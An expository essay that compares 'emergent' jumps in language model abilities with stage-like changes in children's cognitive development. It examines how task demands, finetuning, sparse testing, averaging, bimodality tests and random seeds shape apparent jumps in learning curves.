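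In a computer version of the test, Van der Maas and Molenaar accepted answers without explanations and added questions to catch these children. In some questions, the glasses all had the same shape, so the height of the water gave the right answer, and a child who got these wrong was probably guessing. In others, unequal amounts ended up at the same height in glasses of different widths, so "the same" was wrong.

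They gave this test to 94 children aged 6 to 11, along with a conventional test run by an experimenter. The four children who failed the check for guessing also failed the conventional test. Requiring an explanation on the conventional test made little difference, since the classifications under three scoring rules correlated above 0.96. Changing the test made more difference, since the two versions disagreed about 15 of the 94 children even though they were about equally difficult. The choice of scoring rule may matter more for younger children, who find it harder to explain themselves.

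An experimenter's behaviour can also add to a test's demands. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* describes a well-known experiment by McGarrigle and Donaldson on the conservation of number. More children said the number of tokens in a row was unchanged when a "naughty teddy bear" had disturbed the row than when the adult had rearranged it on purpose. An adult who carefully changes something and then asks about it seems to expect a new answer. But a child might also repeat her first answer because she paid more attention to the bear than to the tokens.

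### Small models on less demanding tasks

Hu and Frank applied this method to 13 openly available language models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured four abilities, each with a more demanding and a less demanding test.

| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | The model writes the missing digits | Researchers compare the probabilities of several given answers | Yes |
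| Solving a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer | The model writes the solution | Researchers compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer | Somewhat, but not significantly |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | A prompt asks which word comes next | Researchers read off the word's probability after the passage itself | Yes |
| Recognising a grammatical sentence | A prompt asks which of two sentences is more correct | Researchers compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes |

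The pattern did not hold in every case. In the Pythia family, the gap stayed roughly flat on three of the abilities, and on the grammar question both Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance at every size tested.

Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on digit patterns and word prediction. The less demanding method gave better scores earlier in training. In word prediction, the direct measure soon levelled off at a high value, while the score on the explicit question kept rising. A researcher using only the explicit question would have thought the model was still learning to predict words, when it was mostly learning to answer questions about them.

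Some of the gap's shrinkage would occur as models improved even if the small ones had no hidden ability. When researchers compare just two answers, as with the puzzles, a model that knows nothing is right half the time, but it will almost never write the correct answer unaided. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that scores 50% with two options and 1% when writing the answer has a gap of 4.6, while a capable model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.8.

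The grammar comparison is better evidence because guessing is right 50% of the time under both methods. The effect was statistically weak (p = 0.046), but word prediction, where guessing also favors neither method, gave a clearer result (p = 0.005).

The puzzles also show that removing a demand does not always reveal an ability that grows with model size. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 is the answer that comes to mind first. Larger models did not generally do better on these puzzles, even when they only had to favour one of two answers, because they strongly preferred the tempting one.

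Hu and Frank showed that task demands can hide an ability more in small models than in large ones, which would make a gradual improvement look steeper. They did not show that any reported jump disappears when those demands are reduced.

### Are emergent abilities just in-context learning?

A test can also require a model to work out what the task is. Researchers often put a few solved examples in the prompt, which the model can use through in-context learning. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models from four families, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, on 22 tasks without these examples. The models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of the two tested memorised knowledge about Hinduism and the other tested grammar with nonsense words, so neither was much of a test of reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that the reported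 reasoning abilities depend on in-context learning.

As Krakauer and colleagues summarise the resulting argument, larger models are predictably better at using examples and following instructions, and this accounts for the so-called emergent abilities. If so, dozens of apparently separate jumps could come from one steadily growing ability that becomes good enough for different tasks at different model sizes.

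But a model that fails without examples may still have the ability the task is meant to test. The examples might supply a method the model doesn't have, or they might just make clear what the question is and how to answer it. In the second case, removing them adds a demand, and the failure is like that of a child who has misunderstood the experimenter. Lu and colleagues' result fits both explanations.

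Instruction tuning is further training on many tasks written as instructions, and it makes a model much better at answering without examples. In a follow-up, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models and compared them with their base models. A tuned model's scores without examples correlated significantly with its base model's scores with examples. They concluded that a model's original training data also limits what it can do after tuning.

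One would expect this if tuning mainly makes existing abilities easier to use, but also if some tasks are harder than others, since any two ways of preparing a model will tend to succeed on the easy tasks and fail on the hard ones. The scores depended on which kinds of task the tuning data included, so the tuning probably taught the models something.

Berti and colleagues doubt that Lu and colleagues' findings still apply, because newer models do very well on difficult mathematics and science questions. But those models have also had much more training after pretraining, so their scores don't show whether that training created the ability or made an existing one usable.

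### Training small models on the task

Finetuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, removes more demands than a prompt can, because the model learns the wording and answer format as well as the kind of problem. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examines how finetuning affects a jump.

They took checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and plotted scores against pretraining loss, as Du and colleagues had. They found the same flat stretch followed by a rise on MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's word problems. Their formula sets the score to a constant floor when the loss is above some value E, and to the floor plus a slope times (E − loss) when it is below.

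After finetuning, the curves had the same shape, but the rise began at a higher loss, that is, in weaker models. More finetuning data shifted the rise further. The shift was about the same for all three model sizes at a given loss. It also appeared with Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of programming problems. Without finetuning, even the LLaMA 2 model with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16% of them.

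Snell and colleagues found that E, the loss at which the rise begins, followed k(log D)ᵅ + C, where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. They finetuned a weak model on smaller and smaller sets, then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate E without finetuning. Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they came within 0.1 of the correct loss on all four benchmarks. The method could predict the rise in models trained with about four times as much compute on MMLU and GSM8K, and about twice as much on the other two.

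The formula puts a corner in every curve, so a good fit can't show that the real curve has one. But Snell and colleagues, like Du and colleagues, still saw the rise on MMLU with a continuous score, before any finetuning. They also saw it on a test of common-sense questions.

### When the jump moves instead of disappearing

These results suggest that if removing a demand from a test makes a jump disappear, the demand produced the jump. If the jump only moves to smaller models, it still needs another explanation. Finetuning moved the rise on MMLU and GSM8K to smaller models without removing it, so by this rule the models' unfamiliarity with the task explains why the rise came at such a large scale, but not why there was one.

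The rule can mislead if every model tested is too strong. Snell and colleagues used CoLA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. After finetuning on all the data, every checkpoint was past the start of the rise, so the flat stretch before it was missing and the jump seemed to have disappeared. With less finetuning data, the flat stretch and the rise reappeared. To show that a jump has really disappeared, researchers need models weak enough to also fail the less demanding version.

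Removing an extra demand from a test can also make a jump disappear by changing what the test measures. Offering answers to choose from raises the score a model can get by guessing, which makes any rise smaller. Training children on the rods may let them succeed by ranking the items instead of reasoning about them. Even when an extra demand produced the jump, the model may still have changed suddenly. If large models succeed because they abruptly learned to use examples in a prompt, the jump reflects a real change in their in-context learning rather than in their arithmetic or logic.

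The other half of the rule has a weakness too, because a jump that moves but doesn't disappear may be due to a demand that nobody has removed yet. It helps to remove one demand at a time, choosing the one that rival theories disagree about. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* describes such a test, from a dispute about when children understand that other people have beliefs. One condition removes what is odd about the question but keeps a complicated story about two people. Children should now pass if they understand beliefs and the odd question was the obstacle, but they should still fail if they only reason about what each person has seen.

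### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Finetuning poses a further problem because it can give a model an ability as well as reveal one. Snell and colleagues leave open whether finetuning brings out abilities the model already has or speeds up a change in the model that more pretraining would have caused anyway.

Some of their evidence supports the view that finetuning reveals ability the model already has. They repeated the MMLU experiment with a method that makes only a very simple change, called a rank-one update, to each table of weights it adjusts. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this means choosing about 8,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The rise moved about as far as it did with full finetuning. If such a small change is enough, most of what the model needs was probably there already, although thousands of adjustable numbers per table still leave room for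 it to learn something.

Other evidence suggests that finetuning teaches the models something beyond what the question is. The rise kept moving as the finetuning data grew, whereas extra examples should soon stop helping a model that only needs to understand the question. On MMLU, giving five examples in the prompt instead of none hardly moved the start of the rise. Prefix tuning, which leaves the weights alone and learns a short artificial opening for the prompt, hardly moved it either. If the weaker models had merely misunderstood the task, one would expect both methods to help more. Snell and colleagues caution that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might have a larger effect.

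To test whether finetuning reveals an ability or teaches it, researchers could finetune models on the format without the content. For MMLU, they could use thousands of multiple-choice questions with lettered answers, all so easy that even the weakest model knows them. If the rise in accuracy then shifted as far as it does after training on real exam questions, the format was the obstacle and finetuning revealed an ability. If the rise did not shift, the exam questions must have taught the models something that the easy ones did not.

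## How sampling and averaging change the shape of a learning curve

Even when the scoring is fair and the task makes no extra demands, testing a learner too rarely can make gradual growth look like a step, and combining results from different learners can hide real steps.

### Testing too rarely

If a child's score on a test rises steadily from 10% to 90% over eight weeks, a psychologist who tests her every six months will probably see the same jump as if she had changed overnight. Two scores show only the average rate of change between them. Her score must have risen at least that fast at some point, but the two scores can't show how much faster it may have risen.

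Adolph, Robinson and colleagues measured this distortion in real records in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?* (2008). Parents of 11 infants noted daily whether their child had performed each of 32 motor skills, such as crawling or standing without support. This produced 261 usable records, each covering one skill in one infant. The researchers then deleted days to imitate testing at intervals of 2 to 31 days, and filled each gap with the last observation they had kept.

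In the daily records, 15.7% showed a single abrupt change. In the rest, the skill switched between present and absent about 13 times on average. One infant switched between standing and not standing 21 times over several weeks. With monthly sampling, 92.7% of the records appeared to show a single abrupt change. Even weekly sampling cut the average number of switches per record from 11.7 to 2.5.

Sparse sampling made these records look like steps because each entry was a yes or a no. With a measured quantity such as height, it makes sudden changes look gradual. Adolph and colleagues describe research in which infants, measured daily, could grow 1.65 cm in one day and then not at all for days or weeks. Measuring them every three months produces the smooth curve of a standard growth chart. The true curve can therefore be smoother or more abrupt than sparse data suggest.

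The reversals in the daily records have more than one possible cause. If an infant's chance of standing on a given day rises slowly from 0 to 100%, there will be many reversals around the middle, when the infant is about as likely to stand as not. There would also be reversals if the infant wavered between two stable ways of moving. The daily records are evidence against a clean switch for most of these skills, but yes-or-no entries don't show whether the infant improved gradually or wavered.

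Timmons and Preacher (2015) warn that testing people frequently can cause practice effects, make participants drop out and make recruitment harder. One family left the infant study after three months because keeping the diary was too grueling. Testing a saved checkpoint of a language model doesn't change it, but widely spaced checkpoints can still hide a gradual change. Du and colleagues tested their models about every 43 billion tokens, so a change that took 5 billion tokens could have looked instantaneous.

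### Following children through the change

Van der Maas and Molenaar tested 101 children often enough to see many of them acquire conservation. The children were 6 to 10 years old at the start and came from four classes at one school. The researchers put a computer in each classroom, and the children took the conservation test in 11 sessions over seven months.

During the study, 31 children used both the correct rule and the rule of choosing the glass with the higher water level. The scores of 24 of them rose sharply between two sessions, within three weeks. The other 70 children showed no significant improvement, which suggests that taking the test repeatedly did not by itself teach conservation.

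Because the 24 children changed at different times, the researchers aligned their records at the moment of change. They then used a regression to compare how well a straight-line trend across sessions and a step at the moment of change described the scores. Together, the trend and the step explained 88% of the variation. The step's estimated effect was about 20 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate (t = 20.25), while the trend's effect could not be distinguished from zero (t = 1.565). The step also explained more of the variation than a sixth-degree polynomial, a curve that can change direction up to five times.

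This comparison is somewhat biased towards the step, because the researchers picked these 24 children for their sharp rises and then aligned the records on those rises. The share of children who changed between two sessions is more informative. If the change takes d weeks and sessions are three weeks apart, the chance that no session falls during the change is 1 − d/3. For that to be true of 24 of 31 children (77%), the change would have to take about five days. This rough estimate assumes that the change takes the same time in every child, that a session always detects a child who is midway, and that the other seven children were seen midway.

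Van der Maas and Molenaar conceded that a continuous acceleration could still explain their data, since a child might pass through every intermediate level in the days between two sessions. Their best evidence against this is one child who switched from nonconserver to conserver during a session, in a pause of about 30 seconds between two parts of the test. The child had answered as a nonconserver in every earlier session and answered as a conserver in every later one. Gradual growth that fast is hard to imagine, but this was a single child, and a sudden jump is only one of the eight catastrophe flags.

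Seven of the 31 children went through an intermediate phase, just before they began to answer correctly, in which they said "the same" even when the amounts differed. A child who always answered "the same" would get three of the six main questions right, because the amounts were equal in those three. A score of half could therefore come from this third rule, without any partial understanding of conservation.

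### Averaging learners who change at different times

An average over all 101 children would have hidden the jumps. If 24 children go from failing to passing at different times over seven months while the others stay the same, the average rises by about 24 percentage points, a little at each session.

In a hypothetical example, ten learners each score 0 until they start scoring 100, the first in week 1, the second in week 2, and so on. Ten other learners each gain 10 points a week.

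| Week | Ten sudden learners | Ten gradual learners | Average in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One at 100, nine at 0 | All at 10 | 10 |
| 5 | Five at 100, five at 0 | All at 50 | 50 |
| 9 | Nine at 100, one at 0 | All at 90 | 90 |

The two groups have the same average every week, even though every gradual learner passes through middling scores and no sudden learner does. For the sudden learners, the average is the percentage who have already switched, so the shape of its curve depends on how their switching times are spread out. If most of them had switched in weeks 5 and 6, the curve would have been S-shaped, but it still wouldn't show how quickly any one of them changed. Averaging training runs with different seeds can hide jumps in the same way.

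Averaging cannot create a jump if the same learners contribute throughout. The gain in the average is the average of the individual gains, so it can't exceed the largest of them. But if the group changes, the average can jump without anyone learning anything, as when the weakest pupils leave a class.

Lining up individual learners' records, as van der Maas and Molenaar did, reveals jumps that averaging hides. But if scores only fluctuate at random, lining them up at each learner's largest rise will produce a false jump. A lucky high score usually falls back at the next test, so researchers need to check that scores stay high after the jump.

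### The vocabulary spurt

Adding up many small achievements can also suggest a change in the learner that never happened. Many psychologists believed that toddlers learn words slowly until they know about 50 and then suddenly speed up. Some attributed this vocabulary spurt to a new insight, such as realising that all things have names.

Ganger and Brent argued in *Reexamining the Vocabulary Spurt* (2004) that the usual tests could not show whether a child's vocabulary growth speeds up suddenly. An influential earlier study had counted ten new words in two and a half weeks as a spurt and found spurts in 13 of 18 children. A visit to the zoo might teach a child enough words to meet that criterion. Every child must also eventually learn faster than that to know 60,000 words by age 18, whether her pace rises suddenly or gradually.

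Ganger and Brent looked for a transition in the rate of learning instead. They used daily word lists that parents had kept for 20 children, each from a different pair of twins. For each child, they plotted new words per day against the number of words already known, and fitted two curves. One was the logistic curve

a / (1 + e^(−b(x − c)))

where x is the number of words known, a is the faster rate that the child settles into, b sets how abrupt the transition is, and c is the number of words at its midpoint. The other was a quadratic curve, which can accelerate steadily but has no transition between a slow rate and a fast one. Each curve has three adjustable numbers, so neither could fit better merely by being more flexible. The researchers counted a spurt only if the transition came between 20 and 90 words and the logistic curve made the data at least 100 times as probable as the quadratic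 did.

Four of the 20 children met this standard. Ganger and Brent then applied it to 17 children from the earlier study and to another researcher's daughter, and found one more. In total, 5 of 38 children (13%) had a spurt, or 7 (18%) counting two borderline cases.

This doesn't show that the other children accelerated gradually, because the two curves often fitted almost equally well. For the researcher's daughter, the logistic curve explained 73.2% of the variation and the quadratic 72.4%. The earlier study's records had only one count every two and a half weeks, which was not often enough to tell the curves apart for many of the children. But the finding removed the main evidence for theories that explained a universal spurt by a universal insight.

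In *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion* (2007), McMurray showed that word learning can accelerate without any change in the learner. He simulated a learner facing 10,000 words. Every word gained one point at each time step, and the learner knew a word once it reached that word's fixed threshold. The thresholds followed a bell curve centred on 4,000 points, so few words were easy and many were of medium difficulty.

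If the standard deviation of such a bell curve is 1,000 steps, the learner knows about 230 words after 2,000 steps and learns about 4,770 more in the next 2,000, even though every word gains points at the same constant rate throughout. As with the ten sudden learners, the total is just the number of switches that have happened so far.

McMurray concluded that acceleration is guaranteed if a child learns many words at once and there are fewer easy words than harder ones. His simulated learner sped up even when each word it learned made the remaining ones harder. It also sped up when he estimated difficulty from word frequency in real speech, although Science News' *Calculating the Word Spurt* notes that many other things affect how hard a word is to learn. Children may still have a naming insight, but faster word learning isn't evidence of one.

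The same reasoning applies to a benchmark. If most of its questions need about the same amount of training and only a few need less, the average score will stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, even if the model improves steadily.

### Looking for jumps inside a smooth loss

Loss is an average over a great many tokens, so it could hide jumps as a class average does. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. It learns the most frequently needed ones first. The quantum in position k on this list is needed for a share of tokens proportional to 1 divided by k to the power α + 1, where α is a positive constant. If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it, the average loss after n quanta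 is approximately

a + C × n^(−α)

where a is the loss that would remain after the model had learned everything and C is a constant. This is a smooth power law like those in the scaling laws, although every piece of learning is all-or-nothing. From real language models, the researchers estimated α at about 0.083. At that value, halving the part of the loss above a takes about 4,200 times as many quanta, so the average would hardly register a single one.

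To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained a small network on a dataset they had built from 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 binary digits was odd or even. The most common subtask made up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth most common about 0.05%. Loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss fell smoothly. Because the researchers built the dataset from separate subtasks, the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language has the same structure.

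The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared seven Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several. They can explain the gradual cases by assuming that those tokens depend on many quanta. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small steps can add up to any curve, and they acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also say that the sharp drops could be noise, and several runs at each size would help to check this. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that their model can accurately predict how loss falls as parameters increase but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps.

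Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for hidden jumps within a single training run. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, and measured its loss on each answer digit every 20 training steps. When they grouped digits with similar loss curves, the groups mostly matched positions in the answer, such as the thousands place. The groups did not separate digits that required a carry from those that didn't, since even in the best group only 51% of the digits involved a carry.

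The researchers then broke the changes in loss down further. Training changes all of a model's weights together, but they could treat this change as a sum of movements in separate directions. Each movement changes the loss by approximately the slope in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature. Their method, POLCA, adds up these effects over training to give a curve for each combination of digit and direction. When they grouped these curves, 97% of the digits in one group involved a carry. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they found groups for grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

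POLCA may have found real structure, but it doesn't prove that the model suddenly learned to carry. It produces a separate set of groups for each direction, and the researchers computed 50 directions, so it had many more chances to find one nearly pure group. Kangaslahti and colleagues also report hidden breakthroughs in about 36% of the groups, and in none when they used the ordinary loss. They define a hidden breakthrough as a point of greatest acceleration that comes after the overall loss has levelled off. Even a gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so this measure shows when a change happened but not whether it was abrupt.

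Loss can also fall suddenly along one direction without a sudden change in the model's answers, because movement in other directions can offset it. The model's actual loss on the digits in these groups changed more smoothly than the separate curves.

### Comparing released models

A chart of released models samples progress at only a few points, each from a different model, which can make gradual learning look like a jump. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), final scores on some tasks jumped from one model size to the next, yet individual models learned the same tasks gradually during training, with large fluctuations. Psychologists have a similar problem. In four studies of cognitive development, *Beyond Structure and Change* found that differences between individuals only partly matched the way individuals change.

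A recent record shows how little one new data point can establish. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of November 11, 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain is about four months of progress at that pace.

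The new score shows that a model can reach this level on these benchmarks, but not that any model jumped. The two scores belong to models from different companies, so no single model went from 169 to 174. A chart of record scores also looks like a staircase even if progress is smooth, because it stays level until a company releases a better model and can never go down. The timing and height of each step depend partly on when companies release their models.

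The size of this step is also uncertain. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which differs by three points from another published score for the same model. That difference is more than half of the five-point step.

The index also averages over very different tasks. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software engineering version. In the benchmark table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scores 64.9% on a robotics simulation, and the next best model listed scores 39.4%. On a computer-use test, the new model leads by only 89.3% to 87.2%. A modest rise in the index can therefore combine a very large gain on one task with a small gain on another.

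A different test might have shown no step. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, so a pass-or-fail chart of that standard would have stayed flat.

Scores from later releases could show whether the best score has begun to rise faster than 14 points a year. But to find out whether Claude Fable 5.2 gained any ability suddenly, Anthropic would have to test closely spaced checkpoints from that model's training.

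## Whether children and training runs fall into two separate groups

Catching a jump in one learner takes many closely spaced tests, so it is easier to test many learners once, around the time they change. If children acquire conservation by switching from one state to another, six-year-olds should score either low or high, with few in between. A histogram of their scores would then have two peaks (a bimodal distribution). If they all improved gradually at about the same age, the histogram would have a single peak that moved up through the middle scores as they got older.

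### Testing for two groups

A histogram of a small sample can have two bumps by luck, so psychologists use statistical tests. One method is to fit a mixture model, which treats the scores as coming from two groups. Van der Maas and Molenaar give the formula

F(X) = p N(μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − p) N(μ₂, σ₂)

where F(X) describes how common each score X is, N is a bell curve and p is the share of children in the first group. Each group has its own average, μ, and its own spread, σ. A program finds the values of these five numbers that make the observed scores most probable. Researchers then check whether two groups fit better than one, with a penalty for the extra adjustable numbers.

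If the score is a number of correct answers, a simpler version assumes that everyone in a group has the same fixed chance of getting an item right. *Detecting bimodality in the analogical reasoning performance of elementary school children* (Hosenfeld, van der Maas and van den Boom, 1997) applied this version to 222 children in grades 2, 4 and 6, using their answers to ten puzzles from a 36-puzzle test. The puzzles were of the type "small triangle is to large triangle as small circle is to what?" A single group with a 62% chance of success per puzzle explained 20% of the variation. Two groups explained 91%, with about a quarter of the children having an 11% chance and the rest an 80% chance. Adding a third group raised this to 97%, but the plot still had only two peaks.

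Visser and Speekenbrink (2014), in *It's a Catastrophe!*, analysed children's scores on a balance scale task. A two-group model outperformed a one-group model, but the one-group model is easy to beat because it gives every child from grade 2 to grade 6 the same chance of success. Any wide spread of ability would contradict it, even a smooth one. The two-group model also outperformed a fairer alternative, in which the chance of success rises smoothly with age.

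Hosenfeld and colleagues also had half of another sample think aloud while solving the puzzles. Each group's chance of success was nearly the same whether or not the children thought aloud, but more children belonged to the successful group when they did. One would expect this if thinking aloud helped some children switch to a better rule. But when 36 children took a second test a week later, the chance of success also rose within both groups, so some of the improvement was gradual.

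A mixture model can fit well even if the scores have only one peak. Hosenfeld and colleagues point out that two bell curves with the same centre and different widths add up to a single peak. Two groups of equal size and spread also merge into one peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart.

The dip test checks directly for more than one peak, without assuming that the scores form bell curves. It uses a graph that shows, for every possible score, the share of learners who scored that much or less. If the scores have one peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, while a second peak makes it steepen again. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, define the dip as the largest vertical gap between this curve and the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could produce. To judge whether a dip could be due to chance,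 they compare it with the dips in random samples from a completely even spread of scores, the single-peaked case that is hardest to rule out.

If learners had only two possible scores, the dip would be half the smaller group's share. An even split would give 0.25, the largest possible value, but a smaller group with 5% of learners would give only 0.025. The test can therefore easily miss a small second group.

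### Conservation scores

In *Stagewise cognitive development*, Van der Maas and Molenaar included bimodal test scores among their criteria for a stage transition. They reanalysed Bentler's 1970 scores for 560 children aged 4 to 8 on a 12-item conservation test and found two clear peaks.

In the Santa Fe Institute's *Complex systems research in Psychology*, van der Maas shows the same scores for eight age groups, each spanning half a year. As children get older, they move from the lower peak to the upper one. The narrow age groups matter because a sample that combined four-year-olds and eight-year-olds could have two peaks even if every child improved smoothly.

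Van der Maas also describes a task in which children aged five to eight predict how high water will stand after someone pours it into a wider glass. The distribution of their predictions has two peaks too. Marking answers right or wrong did not create these peaks, because a predicted height can take any value.

The test doesn't always find two groups. Van der Maas writes that he often looked for several peaks in measures of arithmetic learning and "never found anything convincing", which made him rethink his hypothesis. This makes the conservation result more informative, since children's scores evidently don't always have two peaks.

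### Hundreds of runs of the same recipe

Researchers can train as many versions of a language model as their budget allows by changing only the random seed, but they rarely do. Charts of emergent abilities usually show one training run at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers at each size on two tasks.

In the first task, the model sees two numbers and counts from one to the other. In the second, it adds two long numbers, writing the answer backwards and using markers that show each digit's position. The researchers trained the models on counting sequences of up to 30 numbers and additions of up to 35 digits. They then tested them on counting sequences of 60 numbers and additions of 40 digits, so a model could succeed only by learning a method that also worked on longer problems. They used 250 seeds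 for counting and 200 for addition at each model size, and changed the size by varying either the number of layers or the number of attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use, in each layer.

At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one with high exact-match scores and one with low scores. This split can produce a jump, for example, if successful runs score 90, failed runs score 0, and the share of successful runs rises steadily with size.

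| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 18 |
| B | 40% | 0 | 36 |
| C | 60% | 90 | 54 |
| D | 80% | 90 | 72 |

The most common score jumps from 0 to 90 between sizes B and C, although the share of successful runs doesn't change unusually there. A researcher who trained one model at each size would see a single clean jump 54% of the time, and it could come after A, B or C. Another 39% of the time, the score would fall at least once as the models grew.

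Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern on addition tasks. The most common accuracy across runs rose abruptly at a certain model size. The average accuracy, the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average accuracy of those runs rose gradually, except from two layers to three, when they too rose sharply.

With 200 runs, chance typically moves the share of successes by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the estimates at each size are fairly precise. But the researchers tested only seven widths and eight depths, and the share could have changed more abruptly between those sizes.

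They also drew an ordinary scaling chart for each seed, with one run at each size. Some charts showed a sudden jump and others showed a nearly straight line. The same seed gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each chart is effectively a series of independent draws, like the single runs in the example.

On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider. Among runs that scored at least 50%, accuracy kept rising with width, and the overall average fell only because fewer runs reached 50%. A drop in the average therefore doesn't always mean that larger models are worse at using what they learned.

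### Clusters that remain under a continuous score

Exact match can exaggerate differences, so Zhao and colleagues rescored the models with a continuous measure. For each test answer, they took the loss on the token the model gave the lowest probability, then averaged these losses across answers. They used only that token because errors were rare and averaging over every token would have hidden them. The score changes continuously if the loss on each token does.

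The addition models still formed two clusters. The evidence for two clusters was weaker in counting, because the failed runs were more spread out. About a quarter of the two-layer counting models failed, and these failures formed only a low, wide hump.

The two clusters also appeared at a smaller model size than the one at which the most common score jumped from failure to success. In the smallest models, every run failed on the longer additions. A group of highly successful runs then appeared abruptly, at three layers when the researchers varied depth and at two heads per layer when they varied width. They did not see the failing cluster gradually spread towards higher scores and then split.

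Zhao and colleagues define a task's minimum capacity as the model size at which the successful group first appears. A single run can easily miss it. If 20% of runs succeed at some size, five runs will all fail about a third of the time, and a researcher would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

### Exam questions and English grammar

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues tested the same idea on MMLU, the set of exam questions, by starting with already trained models from the Qwen2.5 family. They put random numbers in place of the weights in the last attention layer and in the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. For each mixture, they made 80 copies with different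 random numbers.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored near 0%. At 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed a smaller share, and at 10% all its copies scored at or above the level of guessing.

The two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and for the smaller model with 10% MMLU questions, the dip test gave p < 0.001. Loss also revealed clusters among low-scoring copies with similar accuracy.

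A model that knows none of the answers but always replies with a letter scores about 25%. The copies near 0% were failing to give valid answers, so the main split was between copies that had relearned the multiple-choice format and copies that hadn't. By contrast, the jump that Du and colleagues found on MMLU started at 25%. The experiment with the copies shows that a task demand can divide models into two groups, but it is weak evidence on whether knowledge of the exam subjects does so.

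The grammar experiment avoided the shortcut. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that just moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, but the two rules gave different questions for the test sentences. A model would score 100% if it always used the correct rule and 0% if it always used the simpler one.

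The training data also included statements that the model only had to copy. Some had a clause in the middle, like the unicorn example, and these encourage a model to learn the correct rule. When they made up 10% of the statements, some of the 80 training runs (each with a different random seed) scored 0% and others 80–100%. Even when all the statements had such a clause, some runs still learned the wrong rule.

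Model size also affected how the scores were distributed. With 90% of these helpful sentences, the three-layer models' scores formed one peak around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but some applied the wrong one, like the children who score below chance on conservation.

In this experiment, the average accuracy jumped from near 0% to about 80% when the share of helpful sentences reached 10%. So the gradual change in the average that Zhao and colleagues saw on the addition task isn't a general rule. Two clusters can exist whether the chance of success rises slowly or quickly.

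### Neither an artifact nor a fixed threshold

The two groups stayed separate under a continuous score for addition, MMLU and grammar. If all-or-nothing scoring had created the groups, a continuous score should have merged them, so this result is a problem for the view that jumps are only artifacts of the metric.

Zhao and colleagues found both successes and failures among models with the same size, data and training recipe. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that an ability becomes available at one fixed scale, because nearly all models below that scale should then fail and nearly all above it should succeed. There may still be a minimum size below which no run succeeds, but above it a model's success can depend on its random seed, so the size at which an ability appears on a chart of single runs is partly due to chance.

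Given these results, a developer would want a forecast to predict both how likely a larger model is to acquire an ability and how well it will perform if it does. One small model that fails a test provides little information about either.

### How one kind of learner can produce two peaks

Two peaks don't always mean two kinds of learner, though. Suppose learners' abilities are spread evenly from −6 to 6, with no gaps or clusters, and the chance of answering correctly follows the Rasch curve for an item of difficulty 0:

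score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

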